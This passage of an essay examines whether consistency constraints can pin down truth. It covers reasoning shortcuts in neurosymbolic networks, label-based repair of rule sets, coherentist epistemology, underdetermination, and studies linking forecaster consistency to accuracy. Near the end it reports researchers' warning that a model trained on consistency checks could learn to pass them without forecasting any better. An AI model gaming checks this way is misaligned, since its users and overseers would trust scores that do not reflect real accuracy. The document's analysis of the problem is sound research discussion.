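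Linking every output to the others does not prevent this, as *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* shows with the three images arranged in a circle. The rules there fix only the differences between readings, so they still hold after the change T, which adds one to every reading, with 0 following 2. T turns the true readings, (0, 1, 2), into (1, 2, 0) and then (2, 0, 1), and all three sets satisfy the rules.

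We could add that the first reading is one more than the third, that all three readings differ, or that their sum is divisible by 3, but all three sets of readings would still pass. With the twelve hours of a clock, we could write 66 rules stating the difference between every pair of readings, and twelve sets would still pass. But if someone tells us that the first image shows 0, the rules determine all the other readings.

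Rules that split the outputs into unconnected groups leave a different kind of freedom. In the example with four digits, one rule links the images of 0 and 3, and another links the images of 1 and 2. If we also tell the network that the image of 1 shows a 1, it must read the image of 2 as a 2, but it can still swap 0 and 3. This leaves two of the eight one-to-one readings, which matches the count in the paper's appendix. The introduction gives four, which would be correct if the network could use a digit more than once, but then there would have been 16 readings to begin with.

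So the circle needs only one label, and the two groups need one each. With 20 unconnected groups that each allowed two readings, about a million combinations would satisfy the constraints, and it would take 20 labels to identify the right one.

A constraint can break a symmetry without being a label. For the self-driving car that confuses pedestrians with red lights, Marconato and colleagues suggest the rule that a red light and a green light are never on together. If a pedestrian appears at a green light, a network that reports the pedestrian as a red light now breaks the rule. This works only if someone thinks of the rule and the training images include such a scene. Marconato and colleagues point out that such a rule can't always be added. For example, nobody can add a rule to ordinary addition without changing what addition means.

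Breaking every symmetry is not always enough either. In MNIST-Half, relabelling the digits of the correct reading cannot produce either of the two wrong readings, because each wrong reading uses a digit twice.

### Repairing a set of rules

Takemura and Inoue tested the effect of adding rules to MNIST-Half one at a time. With the original four sums, which determine only the digits 0 and 1, two of their methods read 41% of the test images correctly. A network gets that score if it reads every 0 and 1 correctly and every other digit incorrectly.

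They then added the rule 0 + 2 = 2. The network already had to read 0 correctly, so this rule forces it to read 2 correctly, and the other sums then determine 3 and 4, leaving only the correct reading. One of the two methods rose to 97%. The other reached only 68%, then rose to 99.5% after they added 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4. Those last two rules were logically redundant, but they came with more training examples and gave the network a more direct signal about each digit. A constraint can therefore help training reach the right answer even when it rules out no further readings.

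The other rule-based methods never got above 28%, even with all seven sums. The correct reading is the only definite one that fits the sums, so these networks must have been breaking some of the rules or spreading probability across several readings. Their failure is evidence about premise 3, that a strong optimizer reaches the feasible set, not about how many answers the rules allow.

In *Constraint-Based Analysis*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino automate the process of adding rules. Their program searches for a wrong reading that passes, chooses an output that it gets wrong, and adds a rule that fixes this output at its correct value. It repeats this until only the correct reading remains. They compared this greedy procedure with random repair on the eight benchmark tasks, allowing the network to give several things the same name:

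| Task | Outputs to name | Rules added by greedy repair | Rules added by random repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | failed | 7.1 on average, with 80% of runs succeeding |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 21 | failed |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | failed | failed |

The rules added in these repairs are labels by the definition of constraint-only supervision, although Takemura, Inoue and Nishino describe them as constraints. Each rule states the correct value of an output, such as "the image of 1 shows a 1", and the program can write it only because someone has given it the right answer. The rules added to MNIST-Half were also labels in effect, because the sum of a digit and a known 0 is the digit itself.

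The number of labels each repair needs still shows how much the original rules narrow the choice. On the digit tasks, one or two labels are enough because the sums determine everything else. On Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, greedy repair ended up labelling every output, so the rules did not reduce the number of labels it needed. Fewer labels might have been enough, since the procedure does not look for the smallest set.

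The failures on SDD-OIA and CLE4EVR do not show that these tasks are impossible to repair. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino attribute the SDD-OIA failure to weak rules, which leave so many readings that each label removes too few, and they call this consistent with the difficulty of finding a smallest repair. But SDD-OIA has only 21 outputs, and labelling all of them must leave a single reading. The greedy procedure, as they describe it, never labels the same output twice, so it should finish within 21 steps, and they allowed it 100. The same argument applies to CLE4EVR, which has eight outputs, so the failures must come from how the procedure ran.

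### How many labels would be enough?

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino also work out limits on the number of labels needed to find the true reading among the one-to-one readings that pass. Suppose there are k wrong readings and r possible names, and someone who knows the truth will name any output we choose. We can use each answer to decide which output to ask about next.

Each answer is one of r names, so it splits the remaining readings into at most r groups. In the worst case, identifying one of k + 1 readings therefore takes at least log_r(k + 1) questions, rounded up. Asking about every output on which the passing readings disagree is always enough, because only the true reading matches all the answers.

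In the four-digit example, eight readings pass and there are four names, so the lower limit is two questions. Two are enough, because asking about the image of 0 leaves two readings, and then asking about the image of 1 leaves one. The upper limit is four, because the readings disagree on all four images. CLE4EVR has 5,760 passing one-to-one readings and eight names, so its lower limit is five and its upper limit is eight.

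A practical strategy is to ask about the output on which the remaining readings give the largest number of different answers. Each answer removes at least one wrong reading, so the strategy takes at most k questions, or the number of disputed outputs if that is smaller. It requires a full list of the readings that pass, which the program can produce for four digits but not for a large task.

By the same reasoning, constraints can reduce the number of labels we need. Without constraints, 40 yes-or-no questions need 40 labels. If constraints reduce the candidates to 1,024, including the truth, ten well-chosen labels could be enough. If the questions are about unrelated events, we still need all 40 labels.

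More data of the same kind does not make up for too few labels. He and Li show that when several assignments pass the constraints, the error rate can be as high as the share of names on which they disagree, even with unlimited training data. After one label in the four-digit example, the two remaining readings disagree on 0 and 3, so the network may still misread half the digits.

Labels can also be much less efficient than these limits suggest, because the limits assume that one label settles how the network reads a thing wherever it appears. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, studied a network that reads three bits together and learns whether the number of ones is odd. They required the network's reading to contain enough information to reconstruct the input, which forces it to read different inputs differently. This reduces the number of readings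 that give the right answers from 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576, but the network they trained still learned a wrong one.

Each label then fixes the reading of only one combination of bits. To leave a single reading, the network needs six labels for the eight combinations, three for the four odd ones and three for the four even ones. The number of labels grows in proportion to the number of combinations, and 21 yes-or-no features have more than two million combinations. Networks that group similar images can need far fewer labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports that one labelled example of each digit raised the F1 score for digits on MNIST-EvenOdd from 4% to 96%.

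Finding the smallest repair is also hard in general. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino start with a list of possible additions, each of which gives the correct values of one or more outputs. They prove that finding the smallest selection that leaves only the truth is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known ones.

The proof starts with no rules, so someone has to supply the value of every output. The task is then to choose the fewest additions that together cover all the outputs, which is a standard NP-hard problem called set cover. Labelling every disputed output is always a valid repair, but no known method can always find the smallest repair quickly, so people who repair large sets of rules may have to accept more labels than they need.

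## Can a false theory agree with itself and with all the evidence checked?

A theory can be consistent, have parts that support one another, and match every observation anyone has made, and still be false. Philosophers have studied this possibility mainly in the debate about coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together with a person's other beliefs. Foundationalists hold instead that some beliefs, such as those that come from looking at something, are justified without relying on other beliefs.

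In this debate, beliefs usually count as coherent only if they obey the laws of logic and probability and also support one another. The philosopher C. I. Lewis, for example, called a set of statements congruent if each one becomes more probable when we assume the rest.

### Equally coherent rivals

In 1907, Bertrand Russell pointed out that a false statement can fit into a coherent story as well as a true one can. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with one set of statements and "Jane Austen died in her bed" with another. We could extend the false story with a trial, a newspaper report and a family cover-up, and each addition would make the others more believable.

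Erik Olsson's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two objections to coherentism that arise from such cases. The alternative-systems objection is that every coherent system of beliefs has possible rivals that are just as coherent and contradict it. The isolation objection is that coherence is only a relation among beliefs, so it gives no reason to think that any of them match the world.

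Russell was arguing against the theory that truth itself consists in coherence. Its defenders reply that only coherence with beliefs people actually hold counts, and that nobody believes Austen was hanged. That reply doesn't help someone who trains a model on constraints, because the training might well produce a model that outputs the story of the hanging.

### BonJour's appeal to observation

Laurence BonJour gave the best-known reply to both objections in his 1985 book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. Some beliefs simply come to us, as when we look out of the window and find ourselves believing that it is raining. BonJour called these beliefs cognitively spontaneous. Under his Observation Requirement, a justified system must contain spontaneous beliefs of kinds that are likely to be true according to the system itself.

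A steady stream of spontaneous beliefs should soon cause trouble for a false system. Someone who believes that it never rains will keep having spontaneous beliefs that it is raining. According to Hauptli's (2013) *Lectures on Bonjour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*, BonJour concluded that a system is likely to match reality if it takes in observations and still stays coherent and stable over the long run. The longer it lasts, the more likely the match. BonJour thought the best explanation for this stability was that our spontaneous beliefs are caused by the things they describe.

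Haack (1997) argued in *Reply to BonJour* that the Observation Requirement is ambiguous. It could mean that the system must include the belief that some of its beliefs come from experience, but a fabricated system can include that belief too. Or it could mean that some of the beliefs must actually come from experience. This second reading guarantees contact with the world, but then justification no longer depends on coherence alone.

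BonJour tried to rule out fabricated systems of belief by requiring that someone actually believe and use the system, since an invented one would soon break down. But people need direct awareness of their own beliefs to know that they meet this condition, and a coherentist cannot appeal to such awareness. In *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997), BonJour conceded that the alternative-systems objection still stands and gave up pure coherentism.

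When a model produces both a theory and the observations that support it, their agreement shows only that the model's outputs fit together. If the observations come from a real instrument, they are an anchor, and the model no longer learns from constraints alone.

Real observations don't rule out every false theory either. Marshall Swain, a critic Hauptli discusses, suggested that religious belief systems and those of people without scientific training can be stable and still give a skewed picture of the world. BonJour also had to rule out a demon that feeds us consistent but false experiences. He argued that a demon hypothesis flexible enough to fit any experience is improbable from the start, whereas evolution could explain why our spontaneous beliefs match the world. William Alston replied that we could just as easily give the demon a motive for producing exactly these experiences. And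 we know about evolution only through the observations in question.

### When agreement between witnesses is evidence

Lewis had taken a more modest position in 1946. He imagined unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may be weak evidence, but witnesses who were lying or mistaken would be very unlikely to tell the same story by chance. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) applies this reasoning to trials in which two witnesses give the same unusual account.

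A small example shows how much depends on the details. One of ten suspects committed a crime, and each is equally likely to be guilty. Two witnesses both name X. Each witness names the real culprit 30% of the time, and their mistakes fall evenly on the other nine suspects. So if X is innocent, each witness has a probability of 0.7/9, or about 0.078, of naming X. If the witnesses are independent, Bayes' theorem gives

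P(X is guilty, given both reports) = (0.1 × 0.3²) / (0.1 × 0.3² + 0.9 × 0.078²) ≈ 0.62.

Other assumptions give very different answers, although the testimony is exactly the same:

| Two witnesses name X, and... | Probability that X is guilty |
|---|---|
| they are independent, and each is right 30% of the time | 0.62 |
| the second copies the first, who is right 30% of the time | 0.30 |
| they are independent, but each is right only 10% of the time, as if guessing | 0.10 |
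| they are independent and right 30% of the time, but half of all mistakes about an innocent X fall on X | 0.08 |

Agreement can be very strong evidence when the witnesses are independent and there are many ways to be wrong. With a thousand suspects instead of ten, one witness who is right 30% of the time still raises X's probability only to 0.30, but two independent witnesses who both name X raise it above 0.99, because two mistaken witnesses are much less likely to pick the same person.

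The third row of the table settles a dispute between Lewis and BonJour in Lewis's favor. Lewis thought that each witness needs at least a little credibility of their own, while BonJour thought independence was enough. If a witness is as likely to name X when X is innocent as when X is guilty, the report multiplies the odds of guilt by one, so any number of independent reports like it would leave the odds unchanged. Michael Huemer and Olsson each published a proof of this.

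There are exceptions if we define independence differently. Suppose each witness names X 10% of the time whether or not X is guilty. But when the first names X, the second also does so 50% of the time if X is guilty and 10% of the time if X is innocent. Agreement then raises the probability that X is guilty to 0.36, even though neither report alone is evidence of X's guilt. Huemer, who later came to doubt his own proof, describes this kind of case in Huemer (2006), his review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence*. He adds that this assumption would be no easier for coherentists to justify than the usual ones. The 2014 article *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* describes another exception, in which the witnesses also agree on incidental details.

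The last row shows what happens when witnesses tend to make the same mistake. Perhaps X has a criminal record, so everyone suspects X first. Each witness then names X 35% of the time when X is innocent and only 30% when X is guilty, so their agreement counts slightly against X's guilt. Lewis assumed that a false witness chooses among a huge number of equally likely stories. Olsson and Shogenji found that the strong link he wanted between agreement and truth depends on such an assumption, the principle of indifference. This principle gives equal probability to alternatives when we have no reason to favour one.

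A single model's answers are a poor match for Lewis's independent witnesses because they all come from the same network. Training them to agree is like letting witnesses compare notes before the trial. Huemer discusses a similar problem with memory, where remembering one thing makes people more likely to "remember" others that fit with it. Statistical methods that estimate accuracy from agreement also need independent errors.

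### A more coherent story can be less probable

Even when witnesses are independent and partly reliable, a more coherent story is not always more likely to be true. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that adding a belief can make a set of beliefs more coherent but less likely to be true as a whole. Merricks quotes their claim in *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (1995) as a challenge to theories that connect justification with truth.

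Olsson uses an animal called Tweety to show that a more coherent set of statements need not be more probable. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety cannot fly. These reports fit together badly until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin. The three statements are more coherent than the first two, but before we hear any reports, the probability that all three are true can't be higher than the probability that the first two are.

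Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that we should compare the probabilities after hearing the reports. Suppose Tweety is equally likely to be any of 100 animals: 49 flying birds, 48 flightless animals that are not birds, a bat, an ostrich and a penguin. Each person is ten times as likely to make their report if it is true as if it is false. Before anyone reports, the first two statements have a 2% chance of both being true, and all three have a 1% chance. After Jane and Carl report, the chance that their two statements are both true rises to 17%. After Rick reports as well, the chance that all three are true rises to 48%.

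The longer story would have had only a 9% chance of being true if, instead of having Rick's report, we had invented the penguin to reconcile Jane and Carl. A model has the same problem when it adds details to make its answers fit together, unless those details come from a separate source of evidence.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, proved that the problem goes beyond adding statements. They considered sets of three statements, each from a different witness, with all the witnesses independent and equally reliable. Let a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the probabilities, before any reports, that none, one, two or three of the statements are false. Let x be the probability that a witness makes a report if it is false, divided by the probability if it is true. After the reports, the probability that all three statements are true is

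a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

They compared two sets that start with the same 5% chance of being entirely true:

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true after reports, if x = 0.1 | All true after reports, if x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Set 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Reliable witnesses rarely make two mistakes, so the main risk is a single false statement, and set 2 does better. Less reliable witnesses make two mistakes more often, and set 2 does worse. If we measure coherence using only the probabilities of the statements themselves, whichever set we rank higher will be less likely to be true at one of the two levels of reliability. Bovens and Hartmann think the best response is to accept that some sets cannot be ranked. The conflict does not arise for pairs of statements with the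 same initial chance of both being true.

Olsson proved a similar result for two witnesses who say the same thing. He assumes we are unsure how reliable the witnesses are, so their agreement changes our estimate of their reliability. Huemer questions the assumption that coherence depends only on the content of the reports. If one witness repeats an unlikely story three times, we learn almost nothing new, but the story is more convincing if three witnesses each tell it once, even though the statements are the same.

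These theorems rule out a general guarantee, but coherence could still be a useful guide to truth. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, described in Olsson's encyclopedia entry, the more coherent set was usually the more probable one for almost all the established measures. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, argue that coherence is probably our best available guide to truth when we lack more direct evidence. This is a good reason to prefer coherent reports from ordinary sources, but much weaker support for training a model on coherence, because an optimizer can settle on exactly those answers that are coherent but false.

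### Theories that fit the same observations

Real observations rule out many false theories, but they can still leave more than one. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Suppose we measure a quantity at times 1, 2 and 3 and get the values 1, 2 and 3. The formula y = t fits, and so does

y = t + c(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)

for any number c, because the extra term is zero at all three times. At time 4, the predictions differ by 6c. A measurement then would fix c, but we could write a new extra term that is zero at all four times, and so on for any finite number of measurements.

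Astronomers faced a real case of this for more than a century. In the system Copernicus published in 1543, the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. In the system Tycho Brahe published in 1588, the Sun circles a stationary Earth, and the other planets circle the Sun. If the orbits are the same, the two systems give exactly the same apparent positions for the planets.

To see why, let e be the Earth's position and p a planet's position, both measured from the Sun. In the Copernican system, the planet's position as seen from the Earth is p − e. In Tycho's system, the Earth is at zero and the Sun is at −e, so the planet's position is −e + p, which is also p − e. The two systems match at every moment, so more observations of the planets' positions could never have distinguished them. In 1610, Galileo observed that Venus has a full set of phases like the Moon's. This ruled out Ptolemy's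 older system but fitted both the Copernican system and Tycho's.

The two systems differ about the stars. If the Earth moves, our line of sight to a star at a fixed position s is s − e, which shifts slightly over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. If the Earth and the stars stand still, apart from the daily turning of the sky, there is no shift. Tycho looked for parallax and found none. Copernicans could reply that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. Since Tycho's instruments were accurate to about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree), this reply required the stars to be at least about 6,900 times as far away as the Sun.

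The Copernicans were right. In 1729, James Bradley reported a different yearly shift in the stars' apparent positions, caused by the Earth's changing velocity. In 1838, Friedrich Bessel measured the parallax of a star at about a third of an arcsecond, or roughly 1/200 of an arcminute.

Even the observed parallax does not rule out every Earth-centred system. If every star also moves in a yearly circle in step with the Sun, its position as seen from the Earth becomes s − e, which gives the same parallax. More measurements of apparent position cannot show that this version is false, just as more constraints of one kind cannot reveal a change that preserves all of them. Newton's laws of motion and gravity provide a different kind of reason to reject it, because the Sun has about 333,000 times the Earth's mass and could not circle the Earth under gravity.

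### Newman's objection

Tycho and Copernicus at least agreed on what "planet" and "circles" meant. Constraints rule out much less if they describe only a pattern of relations without specifying what the relations are. In 1927, Russell proposed that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that we would then know almost nothing about that world except how many things it contains.

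The claim that some relation links four people in a chain is true of any four people, because we can list the pairs Ann and Ben, Ben and Cara, and Cara and Dan, and define the relation as holding between exactly those pairs. The claim becomes informative if we name the relation, for example by saying that Ann is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cara, and Cara is taller than Dan. If all their heights differ, this is true in only one of the 24 possible height orders. Russell accepted Newman's objection.

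Philosophers have since tried to repair the proposal by fixing the meanings of words for things we can observe. The theory must then predict observations correctly, but its other claims still need little more to be true than for enough things to exist. Another repair is to allow only relations that are real features of the world, such as being taller. But we would then need to know which relations are real, and we can't learn that from the structure alone.

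A neural network has less freedom than Newman's argument allows, because its design and inputs limit the patterns it can learn. But the same basic problem arises with the self-driving car that reports a red light whenever it detects a pedestrian. The rules relate "red light" to "stop", but nothing in them ties "red light" to actual red lights.

### Does simplicity pick out the true theory?

Scientists prefer some theories that fit the data over others. Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation*, a discussion of the philosopher Ted Poston's work, lists the features that make one explanation better than another: simplicity, explanatory power and conservatism, which means disturbing our existing beliefs as little as possible. In the example with three measurements, almost everyone would choose y = t.

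Probability theory shows where such preferences enter. For two theories T₁ and T₂ and evidence E,

P(T₁ given E) / P(T₂ given E) = [P(E given T₁) / P(E given T₂)] × [P(T₁) / P(T₂)].

If both theories predict the evidence equally well, the first ratio on the right is one, and the evidence leaves their relative probability unchanged. Simplicity can then matter only through the last ratio, which compares how probable the theories were before the evidence. Someone who relies on simplicity therefore needs a reason to think that simpler theories are more often true. Alan Goldman criticized BonJour on this point for using inference to the best explanation without showing that it leads to truth. Hauptli adds that we can choose only among the explanations people have thought of, which may not include the true one.

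Tycho's case shows that these preferences can conflict. Copernicus could explain the daily turning of the sky by the Earth's rotation, which was simpler and turned out to be right. But conservatism favoured Tycho, and so did the apparent size of the stars. Astronomers of the time judged many stars to be about an arcminute wide. At 6,900 times the Sun's distance, such a star would have been about as wide as the Earth's orbit. Tycho found this absurd, and his objection was reasonable until astronomers understood that the apparent widths were an optical illusion.

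Simplicity probably deserves some trust, because simple theories have often correctly predicted new observations. But that record comes from observed outcomes, so it is evidence from outside the constraints. The record is also a less certain guide to questions unlike those it covers.

In constraint-only supervision, a preference for simplicity can favour the wrong answer. The simplest way to satisfy Stewart and Ermon's walking constraint is to output the same number for every image. Requiring the model to explain how the images differ would rule out that solution, but not the forecaster who reverses every probability. The reversed forecasts take no more words to describe than the originals, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either set.

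## Do more consistent forecasters turn out to be more accurate?

Among existing forecasting models, the more consistent ones tend to be more accurate. But when researchers make a single model's forecasts more consistent, its accuracy can rise or fall.

### What consistency guarantees

The strongest theoretical reason to expect a link comes from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. As *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) explains, he gave two definitions of coherence. Under the first, nobody can combine bets against the forecasts to guarantee a win. Under the second, no rival set of forecasts has a better Brier score whatever happens. The two definitions agree for a finite set of events, so any incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent rival that is certain to score better.

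Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that the same holds for every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. For example, under the Brier score, which is proper, someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.6 expects a score of 0.24 if they report 0.6 and a worse score, 0.2425, if they report 0.65.

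Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. Exactly one of the two must happen, so the average Brier score will be (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26 either way. Changing both forecasts to 0.5 lowers the score to 0.25, again regardless of the outcome.

Geometry shows why this always works. We can plot the two forecasts as the point (0.6, 0.6) and the possible outcomes as the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between the outcomes. The Brier score is half the squared distance from the forecasts to the outcome. Moving from (0.6, 0.6) to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), reduces the distance to both outcomes, so the score improves whichever one occurs. With more events, the coherent forecasts form a solid shape with the possible outcomes at its corners, and moving to the nearest point of the shape still reduces the distance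 to every corner.

The guaranteed gain can be tiny. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.9 and its opposite 0.3, and the event does not happen. The nearest coherent forecasts, 0.8 and 0.2, improve the score only from 0.65 to 0.64, while answering 0.5 to both questions would have scored 0.25. Once the forecasts are coherent, the theorem guarantees no further gain, because no coherent set beats another in every possible outcome. It therefore gives no reason to prefer a good forecaster to one who gives each event the probability that the good forecaster gives its opposite.

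The guarantee also covers only the total error across the forecasts. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.8 and its opposite 0.6, the correction changes them to 0.6 and 0.4. If the event then happens, the total squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.32, but the error on the event itself rises from 0.04 to 0.16, so a user who asked only about the event gets a worse forecast.

### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

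The engine Leela Chess Zero is certainly good at chess. Besides testing it with rotated and reflected positions, Fluri and colleagues ran three other checks on it, using 400,000 positions for each. The engine scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

| Evaluations that should match | Differ by more than 0.05 | Differ by more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| A position without pawns, rotated or reflected | 20.2% | 0.6% |
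| Before and after the engine's own recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% |
| A position with the players' roles exchanged | 0.4% | 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, but some would lose games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate dropped to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

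An engine that searches more positions plays better and gives fewer contradictory evaluations, though consistency improves slowly. When Fluri and colleagues increased the search eightfold, from 400 positions to 3,200, violations fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. If that trend continued, cutting violations tenfold would take roughly 13 to 78 times as much search. Random testing also misses many of the worst cases. With 1,600 positions per search, evaluations that should have matched differed by more than 0.75 on about 0.01% of randomly generated boards, but on 0.08% to 0.2% of boards evolved by an algorithm to provoke contradictions.

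In this experiment, the researchers made the engine stronger and found that it also became more consistent. This does not show that making an engine more consistent improves its play. After comparing engines of different designs, they concluded that consistency does not necessarily correlate with standard measures of playing strength.

### How closely consistency tracks accuracy

Paleka and colleagues directly tested the link between consistency and accuracy, using questions whose answers were known by the time of the study but not when the models were trained. They took 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. They used these to build groups of related questions for each of their ten consistency checks, and asked the models each question separately.

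To calculate the profit a trader could guarantee, they imagined a market that opens at the model's probabilities. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p dollars if the event happens, and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it does not. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. A trader who moves both prices to 0.5 loses 18 cents on whichever one happens and gains 22 cents on the other, for a guaranteed profit of about 4 cents.

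The measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Forecasts for an event and its opposite should add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 miss that total by 0.1, and so do forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, but the trader earns about 1 cent from the first pair and almost 6 cents from the second.

The next table gives the correlation between each kind of violation and the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means that forecasters with larger violations were less accurate.

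| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A and B) lies within the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite add up to one | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event is no more probable than its consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
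| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) equals its average over whether B happens | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| P(A or B) lies within the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Paleka and colleagues tested 15 forecasters built from eight models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and excluded any that did worse than always answering 50%, which left at most 14. With 14 forecasters, chance alone would produce a correlation above 0.53 or below −0.53 about one time in 20. Nine of the 20 correlations for individual checks exceed 0.53, far more than chance would explain, but only the first three checks exceed it on both sets of questions. The −0.36 correlation for negation is within the range of chance, so it is better evidence that this check is uninformative than that consistency does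 harm.

Part of the link must come from a common cause, because more capable models tend to do better at everything. Paleka and colleagues compared the forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam unrelated to forecasting. The correlations were 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for consistency. A second, statistical measure of consistency violations correlated more strongly with Brier scores, at 0.85 and 0.66. Consistency therefore probably adds some information about accuracy beyond general capability, but the sample is too small to say how much.

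### What happens when a forecaster becomes more consistent

To test whether consistency itself improves accuracy, Paleka and colleagues made a model's forecasts more consistent and measured whether they became more accurate. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a question, writes a related one, and gets forecasts for both from an ordinary model. It then calculates how the imaginary trader would move the two prices and returns the new price for the original question.

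One round does not make the forecasts fully consistent. If three successive rewordings of a question get 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the program moves the first to about 0.55 and the second to about 0.65, which still differ. The researchers therefore repeated the process, feeding each round's forecasts into the next. Four rounds with all ten checks would have cost about $2,500 per question even with the cheap model GPT-4o-mini, so they tried only a few combinations. These are the average violations and Brier scores on the news questions after four rounds:

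| Check used to correct the forecasts | Negation violations | Paraphrase violations | Violations of P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Average over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
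| Average over another event | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every correction made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it used. Correcting for negation removed almost 90% of the negation violations, but it more than doubled the violations of the conditional rule and made the forecasts less accurate. The version that corrected for both negation and paraphrase was the most consistent on those two checks but had the worst Brier score. The other two versions were somewhat more accurate than the original model. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method does not reliably improve accuracy or make forecasts more consistent on checks it does not use.

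The loss of accuracy does not contradict de Finetti's theorem, because the theorem applies to the combined score on an event and its opposite, while the Brier score here counts only the original question. If a model handles negated questions badly, the correction mixes a worse forecast into a better one. A coherent forecaster would get the same score on a set of questions as on their negations, but *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1, a more recent model, scored 0.152 on the questions and 0.176 on the negations.

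The gains may also have little to do with consistency. Correcting for paraphrase amounts to averaging the forecasts for several wordings of the same question, which removes some random error even without a constraint. Correcting with another event adds forecasts that may contain information the first forecast missed.

Fluri and colleagues saw hints of the same problem in 2023 when they told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. The share of serious negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious violations between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each increase amounts to only five more cases, so they are weak evidence of harm, but they do suggest that training a model to pass one check won't automatically help it pass the others.

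### The forecaster who always says 50%

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the checks for negation, paraphrase and averaging over another event. It passes seven of the ten checks in total. It fails the rule for conditional probability, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and its forecast for both events happening is 0.5. It fails the three-event version for the same reason, and it fails P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), because 0.5 + 0.5 is not 0.5. Those three checks also have the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. This could be a coincidence, but it makes sense that a check is a better guide to accuracy when a forecaster can't pass it by giving the same answer every time.

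A slightly more careful forecaster passes all ten by treating unrelated events as independent, forecasting a 25% chance that two events both happen and a 75% chance that at least one does. This takes arithmetic and an understanding of how the questions relate, but no knowledge of the events.

Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many varied checks is "difficult without a consistent world model". That is plausible for a model that answers each question separately and has not been trained on the checks. It cannot see its other answers, so something inside it has to keep hundreds of them consistent. But training on the checks makes them easier to pass without a consistent world model, and the researchers warn that a model could learn to score well on consistency without forecasting any better. They suggest training a second model to look for checks that the first would fail. That would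 catch a forecaster that has learned only the usual checks, but not one whose false forecasts are fully coherent.

### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

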